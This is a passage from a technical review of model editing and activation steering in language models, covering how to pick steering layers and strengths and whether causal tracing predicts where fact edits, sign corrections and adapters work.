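The energy is the sum of the squared strengths. For example, if three layers have effects of 1, 2 and 2 per unit of strength and the target shift is 9, the formula gives strengths of 1, 2 and 2, with an energy of $1 + 4 + 4 = 9$. Equal strengths of 1.8 have an energy of 9.7. Using only one of the two better layers requires a strength of 4.5 and an energy of 20.3, while using only the weakest layer requires a strength of 9 and an energy of 81.

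In the full model, steering with equal strength at all layers typically needed two to five times as much energy as the computed schedule, and steering only the last layer often needed about ten times as much. Low energy does not ensure fluent text, because the formula treats a unit of strength as equally harmful at every layer. A steering vector of a given length disturbs the residual stream much more in early layers, where the stream is short, than in late layers, where it is long. Measuring strength relative to the stream's length would shift the schedule towards later layers.

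The main risk of steering several layers is overshooting. Adding a vector of length $a$ at eight successive layers produces a total of about $4.2a$ if each layer removes 20% of what has accumulated, $8a$ if the layers leave it unchanged, and $9.5a$ if each adds 5%. A strength that suits one model may therefore be twice the most that works in another. Each layer in the range also needs its own vector. A sensible procedure starts with a few adjacent layers in the middle of the network, divides the single-layer strength by their number, and increases the strength only while the text stays fluent.

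## Whether the place of a computation is the place to change it

A full layer sweep takes many runs, so researchers often look first for the layers where the model carries out the relevant computation, then intervene there. This assumes that the best place to change a computation is where it happens. Experiments on facts, signs in mathematics and misspelled questions have tested this assumption, and it failed for a different reason in each case.

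### What the argument assumes

Causal localisation means showing that the output depends on an activation at a given layer. Researchers do this by patching or by ablation, which removes the activation or replaces it with an average. Information can be readable from an activation even if the output doesn't depend on it. Editability is separate from both, and means that a chosen change at that layer gives the wanted result without spoiling anything else.

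Patching can show where a computation happens only if it is restricted to certain positions, or to the output of an attention step or MLP. If one replaced the whole residual stream after layer 10, at every position, with the stream from another text of the same length, the model would continue exactly as it does for the other text, because the later layers have no other input. The same is true after layer 20, so the result would not distinguish between the two layers.

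The argument "the computation happens here, so intervene here" needs four premises:

- *The measurement is right.* It finds the layers that carry out the computation, and not, for example, layers that only pass on the result.
- *The computation is in one place.* No other layer does the same work or makes up for a change.
- *The available change is like the one in the experiment.* Patching inserts an activation from a real run, whereas a steering vector or a trained update has to approximate it.
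- *No other place works as well.* Otherwise the layer may be suitable, but knowing where the computation happens was no help in choosing it.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

The argument became influential through work on factual recall. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL looks up facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown":

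- In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers store all its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but set one activation, at one layer and position, back to its clean value.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of the right answer that it brings back:

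$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15 of 48. Restoring MLP outputs at the same position recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. A second peak appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction is computed from that position. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

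To test this, they changed the weights of a single MLP with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the MLP's second weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k_*$ is the activation inside the MLP at the subject's last token. The new value $v_*$ comes from an optimisation that searches for an MLP output that makes the model answer, say, "Paris". ROME then changes $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

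$$\Delta(Wk) = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. For $k = k_*$ the fraction is 1, so the subject gets the full change. A subject for which the fraction is 0.05 gets 5% of it.

In a test on about 7,500 invented facts, the edited model preferred the new answer in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not change, it preferred the old answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at other layers and positions. Edits carried over to new wordings best at the last subject token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, and they took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) describes a successor method that also begins by tracing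 to find the MLP layers to edit.

### Editing facts where tracing does not find them

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing also predicts whether an edit to an individual fact will succeed. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but the usual methods, which edit layers 4 to 9, could still change them.

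Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact's tracing effect predicts the success of editing it with ROME in GPT-J. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

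These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from the last layer, and there was little variation left for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other measures of success, for GPT-2 XL and for a second dataset. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and reinforcing it, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained by the layer alone. It added the most in a version that imitates tracing, where the edit has to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject. Even in that version, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

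The premise that no other place works as well fails here. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can override what several others have added to the residual stream. ROME makes this easier because it searches for any vector that leads the remaining layers to the new answer. This search can succeed even if the edited layer doesn't store the old fact.

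### Later results on facts and truthfulness

More recent studies mostly support Hase and colleagues. Tracing can place the same fact at different layers depending on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third wording. This variation makes it doubtful that tracing shows where the model stores the fact, at least to within a single layer.

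Choosing a separate layer for each fact may not be necessary. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of three models and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. The single layer was usually almost as good. The largest gaps were on a set of biographical facts, where the success rate in GPT-2 XL was 0.89 with the best layer per fact, 0.83 with the best single layer and 0.69 with the layer that tracing selects. In Gemma 3 12B, the rates were 0.93, 0.85 and 0.68.

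Tracing is still used, however. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, uses it to choose layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8 to 14 in OLMo2-7B. Some evidence also supports it. In a version of Gemma 3 that processes images, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that layers chosen by tracing did slightly better than the last three layers on most measures. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and words with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. Both papers compared only a few options, and they compared averages rather than results for individual facts. Tracing may therefore point to a reasonable range of layers without identifying the best one.

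Edits may work better if they target the layers that look up a fact. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguish these layers from those that extract the fact for the answer. Tracing measures effects on the output, so they expected it to favour extraction. If an edit changes only the extraction, the old fact remains in the residual stream, and a differently worded question may bring it out. For facts about athletes, they located the lookup by training a probe at each layer to predict the athlete's sport and selecting the MLPs where its accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new facts held up better when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the models on half of the old facts. Edits guided by tracing were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. On this account,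 tracing fails the first premise because it finds the layers that extract the fact rather than those that look it up.

The success of an edit at one place is also unreliable evidence that the computation happens there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) selected the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads from which a probe could best distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding difference-of-means vectors at these heads made the model more truthful, while doing so at random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits instead, 16 random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and nearly as well as fine-tuning across all layers. Of 24 random heads tested singly, five were enough by themselves, and none of the five had high probing accuracy.

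Location therefore seems to matter less when the edit has more freedom. The quality of a difference of means depends on the activations it comes from, so it needs a place where the concept is clearly readable. An optimised edit can exploit whatever the later layers do with the output of almost any head. ROME's values are also optimised, which may be one reason it works at so many layers.

### Who writes the minus sign

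Weight edits are permanent and steering is not, so the two could depend on location differently. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) tested steering on an unusually small target, a single wrong plus or minus sign. They used five open-weight models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, which computed determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrated by parts. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated a determinant correctly except for one sign and answered 323 instead of 83.

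The researchers replayed each solution up to the sign and applied the logit lens at every layer. They recorded the lead, which is the score of the sign the model wrote minus the score of the other one. Depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70 to 100% of the errors. They then calculated how much each MLP added to the final lead directly. If $m_\ell$ is the MLP's update, and $w$ and $r$ again stand for a token's row in the unembedding and the divisor in the final normalisation, this contribution is

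$$c_\ell = \frac{(w_{\text{written}} - w_{\text{other}})\cdot m_\ell}{r}$$

A few late layers stood out in most models, such as L77 and L79 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers.

To steer, they subtracted a "minus" direction at these layers. The table shows the results for determinants at the highest strength.

| Model | Errors with a peak in the last quarter | Wrong minus signs changed | Correct minus signs changed | Correct plus signs changed |
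|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 42% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 1% | 4% |

A random vector of the same size changed only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs across both tasks, so the effect of steering depends on the vector's direction. Steering worked better in integration by parts, where it changed 81% of the wrong minus signs in Llama and 76% in Mistral, but still only 4% in Phi. Phi's errors were the most consistently late and the hardest to steer, as Agarwal and colleagues had predicted before they scored the final test cases.

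The late peaks are limited evidence of localisation, because the logit lens approaches the final prediction mainly in the later layers for text in general, and in four of the five models the sign also peaked late in simple subtractions that the models got right. A peak shows where the sign becomes aligned with the output, but ablation is needed to test whether the model depends on the layers that write the sign. Removing the sign direction from five late layers together lowered the lead substantially in Llama and Qwen, but had almost no effect in Mistral and Phi.

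Agarwal and colleagues explain resistance to steering mainly by redundancy and the size of the model's lead. In Phi, about 15 late layers write the same sign, and the median lead was 17.8 logits. If 15 layers contributed equally to that lead, removing two of them would still leave about 15.4. But even ablating the 15 layers with the largest contributions lowered the lead by only 1.34, so something else must also supply the sign or make up for the loss. The computation in Phi therefore isn't all in one place, although the study doesn't fully explain where the rest of it happens.

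The other explanation is that some layers counteract the change. In Qwen, L75 and L78 push towards minus, while L77 pushes the other way when the model is writing a plus. Steering doesn't alter L77, and Agarwal and colleagues think such opposition may be why steering changed fewer than half of Qwen's correct minus signs.

Agarwal and colleagues also distinguish two ways to write a sign. A *stamp* pushes towards minus regardless of which sign the model is writing. L75 in Qwen is an example, because it pushes against plus even when the model ends up writing it. An *amplifier* strengthens whichever sign is already ahead, as L79 does in Llama. They suggest that stamps are easier to steer than amplifiers, but their results don't fit this well, because Llama has the clearest amplifier and is still easy to steer.

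A simple calculation suggests why. Let $x$ be the lead of minus over plus before the layer, and suppose that steering subtracts $u$ from it at that point. The lead afterwards is

$$\text{stamp: } (x - u) + s, \qquad\qquad \text{amplifier: } (1 + g)(x - u)$$

To turn the minus into a plus, $u$ has to exceed $x + s$ with a stamp but only $x$ with an amplifier, which then strengthens the plus. An amplifier therefore makes steering harder after it and easier before it. Phi has both types, so its redundancy and large lead better explain its resistance to steering.

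The steering reduces the number of minus signs in four models. But if the goal is correct signs, it does more harm than good in most cases. The direction represents "minus" rather than "wrong", so the steering also removes correct minus signs, including 95% of those in Llama's determinants. It therefore acts at the right layers but usually doesn't make the desired change. Integration by parts in Qwen is an exception, where the steering changes 37% of the wrong minus signs and no correct ones.

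All these results concern one token in a replayed solution. The researchers could not score complete solutions at scale, because at high strengths the models often did not reach a readable final answer.

### Repairing the effect of typos

A third type of intervention trains a small addition to the model, called an adapter. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, wanted to make models more robust to typos, scanning errors and similar noise. In five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, they measured three things at each layer:

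- Sensitivity is how far the noise moves the activations, measured as 1 minus the cosine between the average activation for the clean text and that for the noisy text.
- Causality is the share of failed problems that the model solves after all when the researchers patch in the clean activation at that layer.
- Repair is the change in accuracy on noisy text after training an adapter on a window of about five layers.

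The adapters used LoRA, a common method that leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction $BA$ to add to it, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices with far fewer weights than $W$.

Patching should restore every failed answer when it replaces the activations at all layers. In three of the models it restored at most 67%, so Labiosa and colleagues based their main conclusions about causality on the other two, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. In both, patching worked best in the first eight or so layers, and sensitivity and causality were negatively correlated, with coefficients between −0.72 and −0.88. But neighbouring layers are so similar that these correlations are based on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers.

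The next table shows how many percentage points adapters added to or subtracted from accuracy on noisy maths problems. Layers are counted from zero. The table leaves out Mistral, because the training settings didn't suit it, and Gemma, because adapters had almost no effect on it.

| Model | L0 to L4 | L5 to L9 | Worst window | Deepest window | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −5.3 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
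| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −4.0 | −7.8 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | −6.4 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Most adapters made the models worse at the task they were meant to improve, and only those near the end did no harm. The results show that the early layers where patching helps are poor places for an adapter, but Labiosa and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the layers their diagnostics pointed to were the worst places. In Phi-3.5, patching pointed to L1 to L8, where adapters lowered performance by about one point, but the worst window came later. In Llama-3, the effect of patching peaked at L1, but the adapter on L0 to L4 did less harm than the one on L5 to L9. Sensitivity to noise was even a roughly correct guide in that model, because noise had more effect towards the end and adapters also tended to work better there. In Qwen, patching was unreliable, though statistics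 of the weights had pointed to the worst window.

Inferring where to adapt a model from where a patch works assumes that the two changes are similar, and here they are not. A patch inserts exactly the right activation for one noisy input and leaves all other inputs alone, whereas an adapter has to learn a single correction that also changes how the model processes clean text.

Labiosa and colleagues add that an early adapter disturbs every layer after it. They found that adapted models processed clean text differently in all later layers, and the total difference was largest for the earliest adapters. This can't fully explain the damage, because the first window was not the most harmful in any of the three models. The damage was also much smaller on multiple-choice questions, possibly because errors build up over long written solutions.

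### Where localisation still helps

Tracing has been more useful for choosing a token position and a type of component than for choosing a layer. Hase and colleagues point out that it drew attention to MLPs and to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found the same position in two diffusion models, even though these models can also attend to later tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token and much less well after the subject. The layers where edits worked best overlapped with those from tracing but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly.

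Localisation can also reduce the number of parameters that need to change. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) uses corrections people made to AI agents' work to compare fine-tuning all layers with fine-tuning only the band that causal tests had identified. In a Qwen model, training only L24 to L31 gave similar results with 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million. The researchers had predicted in advance that the depth of the causal peak would indicate which model families did better with the restricted version, but it did not.

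Locating a computation can also show whether it is concentrated enough for a single intervention to change it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes two similar tasks in which a model has to track a changing state. In one, cutting a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect under study. In the other, cutting any single component removed at most 24%, and cutting four connections together removed about 69%. An intervention at one connection is therefore likely to work in the first task but not in the second.

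Steering can sometimes work at layers where ablation has no effect. In Mistral, removing the sign direction from the late layers had almost no effect, but subtracting a larger amount of it at late layers changed many signs. Those layers could still influence the output, and the ablation showed only that the model didn't need their contribution. In LLaVA, neither erasing nor steering the image tokens in deeper layers had much effect, because the model hardly used them by then.

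## Predicting a good layer before steering

Researchers may still need a layer sweep even when they know where a computation happens. A sweep is slow because they have to try every layer at several strengths and score many answers for each combination. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating and scoring 100 answers from Llama-3.3-70B took about five and a half minutes. Testing nine strengths at each of the model's 80 layers would require 720 such runs, or about 66 hours for a single concept.

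*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a shorter sweep in two stages. The researchers first tried every layer at strengths of −1 and 1, then tested strengths from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.5, in the nine layers around the best one. For a model with 32 layers, this takes 118 steered runs instead of 256. Several groups have tried to reduce the number of runs further by computing a score for each layer before steering.

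### Logit-lens accuracy

Billa uses the logit lens to predict a good layer for steering. Each test prompt has one correct next token, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". The logit-lens accuracy at a layer, $A_{\text{lin}}$, is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct token first in the whole vocabulary.

A second measure, $A_{\text{mlp}}$, comes from a nonlinear probe. A small network $f$ learns a correction to the activation, and the unembedding is then applied to the corrected vector $h_\ell + f(h_\ell)$. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe gap:

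$$\Delta(\ell) = A_{\text{mlp}}(\ell) - A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)$$

A large gap suggests that the activations contain the answer in a form that does not yet point towards the right token. Together with a measure of how strongly random disturbances affect the output, these numbers make up what Billa calls the Linear Accessibility Profile. It distinguishes three cases:

| Nonlinear probe | Logit lens | Interpretation | Prediction |
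|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept is absent at this layer | No steering method works |
| High | Low | The concept is present but not output-aligned | Difference-of-means vectors fail, but other directions, such as those from a sparse autoencoder, may work |
| High | High | The concept is output-aligned | Difference-of-means vectors work |

Most of the experiments use Gemma-2-2B, whose 26 layers are numbered L0 to L25. For all five types of prompt, logit-lens accuracy was zero up to L15 and rose steeply between L18 and L24. The probe often succeeded much earlier, with 91% accuracy at L5 for sequences such as the days of the week.

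| Type of prompt | Model's own accuracy | Best logit-lens accuracy | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 78% | 71% (L24) | 95% |
| Arithmetic | 66% | 69% (L23) | 90% |
| Opposites, plurals and past tenses | 62% | 51% (L24) | 65% |
| Analogies | 72% | 45% (L24) | 63% |
| Geography | 60% | 28% (L25) | 100% |

To test whether logit-lens accuracy predicts how well steering works, Billa chose one answer for each type of prompt, such as "Spanish" for geography. The steering vector was the mean activation on prompts with that answer minus the mean on all others. Billa then added the vector to the activations on the other prompts and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose. Across the 26 layers, the correlation between logit-lens accuracy and this rise was between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the type of prompt. Part of the correlation arises because both quantities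 increase with depth. After controlling for depth, the correlation was 0.51 for all types together and no longer significant for geography alone.

Billa separately tested which concepts can be steered at all, using matched pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", with similar prompts and equal numbers of examples. Across 24 such pairs, the correlation between a concept's highest logit-lens accuracy and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. For mixed concepts, which differed in the number of possible answers and the wording of the prompts, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant.

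Some of the high correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. Among pairs with logit-lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B. The score can therefore rule out many concepts, but in some models it is only a rough guide to how well the remaining ones can be steered.

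### What the logit lens adds

A score for choosing a layer should do better than a fixed rule. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy gave at least 99.6% of the largest possible effect for every type of prompt. Always steering at L24, the next-to-last layer, gave 92% for arithmetic, 79% for geography and almost 100% for the other three types. The score's results also depend on excluding the last layer, where logit-lens accuracy for geography peaks but steering had almost no effect. The steering vectors for opposites came from only four prompts with the chosen answer, and those for analogies from only three.

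Probes also may not reliably distinguish absent concepts from present ones, because a probe may learn the task itself. To continue a list of weekdays, a probe only has to recognise "Wednesday" and learn that "Thursday" follows. "Wednesday" is already in the embedding, so the probe could succeed before the model has computed the next day.

The table above shows a sign of this in geography, where the probe gave the right answer every time, although the model did so for only 60% of the prompts. "Spanish" is the answer to 56 of the 564 geography prompts, so the same answers appeared many times in the probe's training data. In analogies, where even the chosen answer, "dark", was correct for only three prompts, the probe did worse than the model. The model may also encode some answers that it doesn't give as its next word. A control task with randomly assigned answers would help show how much the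 probe had memorised. This doubt affects the boundary between the first two cases but not the choice of layer, which depends only on the logit lens.

Billa attributes the score's success to the added vector's direct effect on the token scores. Like the logit lens itself, this explanation leaves out how the later layers respond, which matters much more in the middle of the network than near the output. A vector added at L13 could work entirely through later layers, and the logit lens would not predict its effect.

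It is also debatable whether raising one token's probability near the output changes a concept. At a late layer, the difference in activations between prompts followed by "Spanish" and other prompts is mostly the direction that favours the token "Spanish". Adding that direction makes the word more likely, whether or not it changes anything else the model represents about the country in question.

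Billa's longer completions are somewhat better evidence. With a vector from "London" to "Paris" at L22, Gemma-2-2B continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the same kind of vector at L13 changed nothing. The rest of the L22 completion also fits Paris, but that is likely once the model has written "Paris".

### Why late layers work in some studies and not in others

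These results seem to contradict the emotion-steering sweeps, in which vectors worked best around the middle of Qwen and had almost no effect in its last three layers, but the studies measured different things. Billa measured the probability of one answer token, which a late vector can raise directly. Wang and colleagues measured the tone of whole passages, which requires the model to produce suitable content over many tokens.

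The best evidence that this matters comes from Robertson and colleagues, who steered the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B towards 20 traits and had another model rate whole answers for the trait and for coherence. For 15 traits, including humour, flattery and moralising, the best layer they found was between 14 and 19. In the base version of the model, the logit-lens accuracy Billa measured is still zero at layer 14 and only begins to rise at layer 19.

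Four other traits had their best layer at 24 or 25. Three of them are habits of mentioning particular things, namely the Golden Gate Bridge, Google, and charts and graphs. The fourth is hedging, which depends heavily on words such as "potentially". A late vector that favours a few words at every position could produce these traits without any further processing. But the rule has exceptions, since references to the sea, cooking and numbers also depend on particular words and worked best between layers 15 and 19. (The remaining trait, a professional tone, did best at layer 2, perhaps because the model already writes that way.)

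In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered models towards personality traits and measured only the probability of the answer, "Yes" or "No", that matched the trait. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering conscientiousness at layers 33 to 35, close to the output, gave the matching answer a probability of 85%, compared with 52% for layers 21 to 23. Late steering can therefore work for an abstract trait when the measured outcome is a single token. In Llama-3-8B, however, steering the same trait at layer 15 also raised the probability, so a single-token measure does not always favour late layers.

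The measure is probably the main reason for the conflict, but the studies also differ in what they steered. The answers to Billa's geography prompts are facts, and according to the tracing experiments on GPT-2 XL, attention copies a fact to the end of the prompt only in later layers. A vector computed at the end of the prompt at L13 may therefore contain little about the answer, whereas information about the tone of a text may already be available. Steering strength also differed, because Billa added the raw difference of means, whose length varies between layers, while Wang and colleagues scaled their vectors to the residual stream.

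Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, measured the same five behaviours with multiple-choice answers and with free text, but built new vectors for each format. A decisive experiment would use one model, the same vectors and the same relative strength at every layer, and score both a single token and a passage, for a fact and for an emotion. If the measure explains the conflict, the token score should peak late and the passage score in the middle for both concepts. If the type of concept explains it, both scores should peak late for the fact and in the middle for the emotion.

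Low logit-lens accuracy does not rule out steering the tone of a text. For the words "positive" and "negative", the highest accuracy in Gemma-2-2B was 0.13, and steering raised the probability of the target word by at most 0.019. Refusal has no single answer token, so Billa instead measured how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests. By that score, the middle layer of a small Llama model already looked suitable.

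### Scores that need no answer token

Four other scores use only examples with and without a behaviour. Hundia and colleagues measure how far apart the two groups are. Robertson and colleagues measure how closely the directions of the differences between paired examples agree, and Nguyen and colleagues measure how widely those differences are spread. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) measure attention to an instruction that brings out the concept.

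| Score | Data | Best result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class separation, $d'$ (Hundia and colleagues) | Activations that also give the steering vector | 5 steered runs instead of 110 gave a median of 89% of the best layer's gain | Only 33% with another way of building the vector |
| Agreement at the end of the prompt (Robertson and colleagues) | Paired activations at the last prompt token | About 40% fewer trials to reach 95% of the best result | Clearly worse results in 8 of 60 cases |
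| Spanning-tree length (Nguyen and colleagues) | Paired activations after the answer | Better than a random layer in all five models | Small gains in most models, measured on one token |
| Attention to an instruction (Davarmanesh and colleagues) | Attention weights for prompts with the instruction | High-scoring layers steered more concepts than low-scoring ones | Steering all layers was best in the smaller model |

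**Class separation.** To compute $d'$, Hundia and colleagues project each activation onto the line through the two class means and rescale it so that the means lie at −1 and 1. They then divide the distance between the means by the typical spread around them:

$$d' = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

Here $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations of the two classes. Halving both from 1 to 0.5 doubles $d'$ from 2 to 4. Unlike the separation curve, $d'$ includes only the spread along the steering direction. It can also rank layers at which a classifier is already perfect. Ordinary linear probes in Billa's experiments were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so their accuracy gave little help in choosing a layer. For sequences, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer.

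Hundia and colleagues tested $d'$ on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. Their full sweep covered 22 layers at five steering strengths. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement, and the best of the three layers with the highest $d'$ gave 97%.

For free text, the result depended on which activations were used to build the vector. Averaging over all response tokens gave medians of 89% for the top layer and 100% for the best of three. Using the last prompt token gave 80% and 99%, and using the last response token gave 33% and 90%. Some individual misses were larger than the medians suggest. In Llama, with vectors from the end of the prompt, the top layer raised the hallucination score from 0.28 to 0.44, while the best layer raised it to 0.97.

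Hundia and colleagues did not compare $d'$ with a random choice among the same 22 layers. If most of those layers work reasonably well, three random ones might also do well. Nguyen and colleagues made such a comparison with a closely related score, $D$. For two classes of equal size,

$$D = \frac{d'^2}{d'^2 + 4}$$

so both scores rank layers in the same order, apart from differences in how the researchers scaled the activations. In three of five models, the layer with the highest $D$ did slightly worse than a random layer. Nguyen and colleagues used one fixed strength, however, whereas Hundia and colleagues chose the best of five for each layer. The evidence for $d'$ is therefore promising but not settled.

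**Agreement of contrast vectors.** Robertson and colleagues defined each trait, had the language model GPT-5 write five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions for it, and combined every pair with every question. Subtracting the activations within each pair gives $N = 500$ difference vectors per layer. After scaling them to length 1, the researchers average the cosine over all pairs of these vectors. A short calculation shows why this average, $\mathcal{A}$, should matter:

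$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat v_i \Big\rVert^2 = \frac{1 + (N-1)\,\mathcal{A}}{N} \approx \mathcal{A}$$

If $\mathcal{A}$ is 0.81, the mean vector has a length of about 0.9, so the individual differences point in nearly the same direction. If it is 0.04, the length is only 0.2, because the differences mostly cancel out.

This score narrows the search to a group of layers. Robertson and colleagues kept the 15 layers with the highest agreement and used an optimisation program to find the best layer and strength among them. Across three models, narrowing the search reduced the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2, and the final result hardly changed. In Gemma-2-2B, 15 layers are more than half the model, so the score narrows the search only a little. The reduction in trials was largest in Llama-3.3-70B.

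The method fails when agreement at the end of the prompt is a poor guide to the response. For the Golden Gate trait in Gemma-2-2B, agreement peaked in early layers, and the 15 selected layers did not include 24 and 25, where steering worked best, so the rating fell by about nine points out of 100. Robertson and colleagues therefore also compute agreement for activations averaged over the response. If the two curves have a correlation below 0.2, they search the top 15 layers of both, which reduced clear failures from eight to four.

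Low agreement can also be a sign that a concept will be hard to steer at any layer. For some traits, such as frequent use of numbers, the direction is consistent within each question but changes from question to question. Concepts whose directions varied more between questions tended to need more trials and reach lower final scores, although both correlations were moderate.

**Spread of the differences.** At each layer, Nguyen and colleagues treat the difference vectors as points and connect them with the shortest possible set of lines, called a minimum spanning tree. The layer with the longest tree gets the highest score. Disagreement between examples therefore raises this score, though it lowers the score that Robertson and colleagues use.

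It can also contradict class separation. Suppose that one multiplies every example's deviation from its class mean by $\sigma$ while the means stay where they are. Let $B$ be the variance between the classes along the steering direction, $W$ the variance within them and $\mathcal{L}$ the length of the tree. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(\sigma) = \sigma\,\mathcal{L}(1), \qquad D(\sigma) = \frac{B}{B + \sigma^2 W}$$

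If $B = W$, doubling the deviations doubles the length of the tree and lowers $D$ from 0.5 to 0.2. The two scores can therefore rank layers in opposite orders, but this example doesn't show which ranking is better for steering. There is no obvious reason why an average should make a better steering vector when the examples differ more.

Nguyen and colleagues got mixed results when they compared their score with LayerNavigator, an earlier method that combines class separation with agreement. They made 15 comparisons, steering one, two or three layers in each of five models. The main version of their score won seven, tied one and lost seven. A version that first scales every difference to length 1 won ten, tied one and lost four. Its largest gains came from Qwen2.5-3B, where it chose layers close to the output. Because the outcome was the probability of "Yes" or "No", those layers may not work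 for whole passages. W2S-Multi, a competing method that tests layers by steering them, reached a higher average probability (81% compared with 79%) but took about twice as long.

**Attention to an instruction.** Davarmanesh and colleagues collected prompts with and without an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." At each layer, they tested how often the token they used to build the steering vector attended to the instruction significantly more than expected by chance. The layer's score is the average over attention heads and prompts.

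For 25 concepts, steering the highest-scoring layers worked better overall than steering the same number of lowest-scoring ones. But steering all layers worked best in Llama-3.1-8B, and steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best in Llama-3.3-70B. So the score ranks layers but doesn't show that any should be left out. Scores were highest in layers 5 to 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, mainly in the earlier layers of Llama-3.3-70B, and in the later layers of two larger Qwen models.

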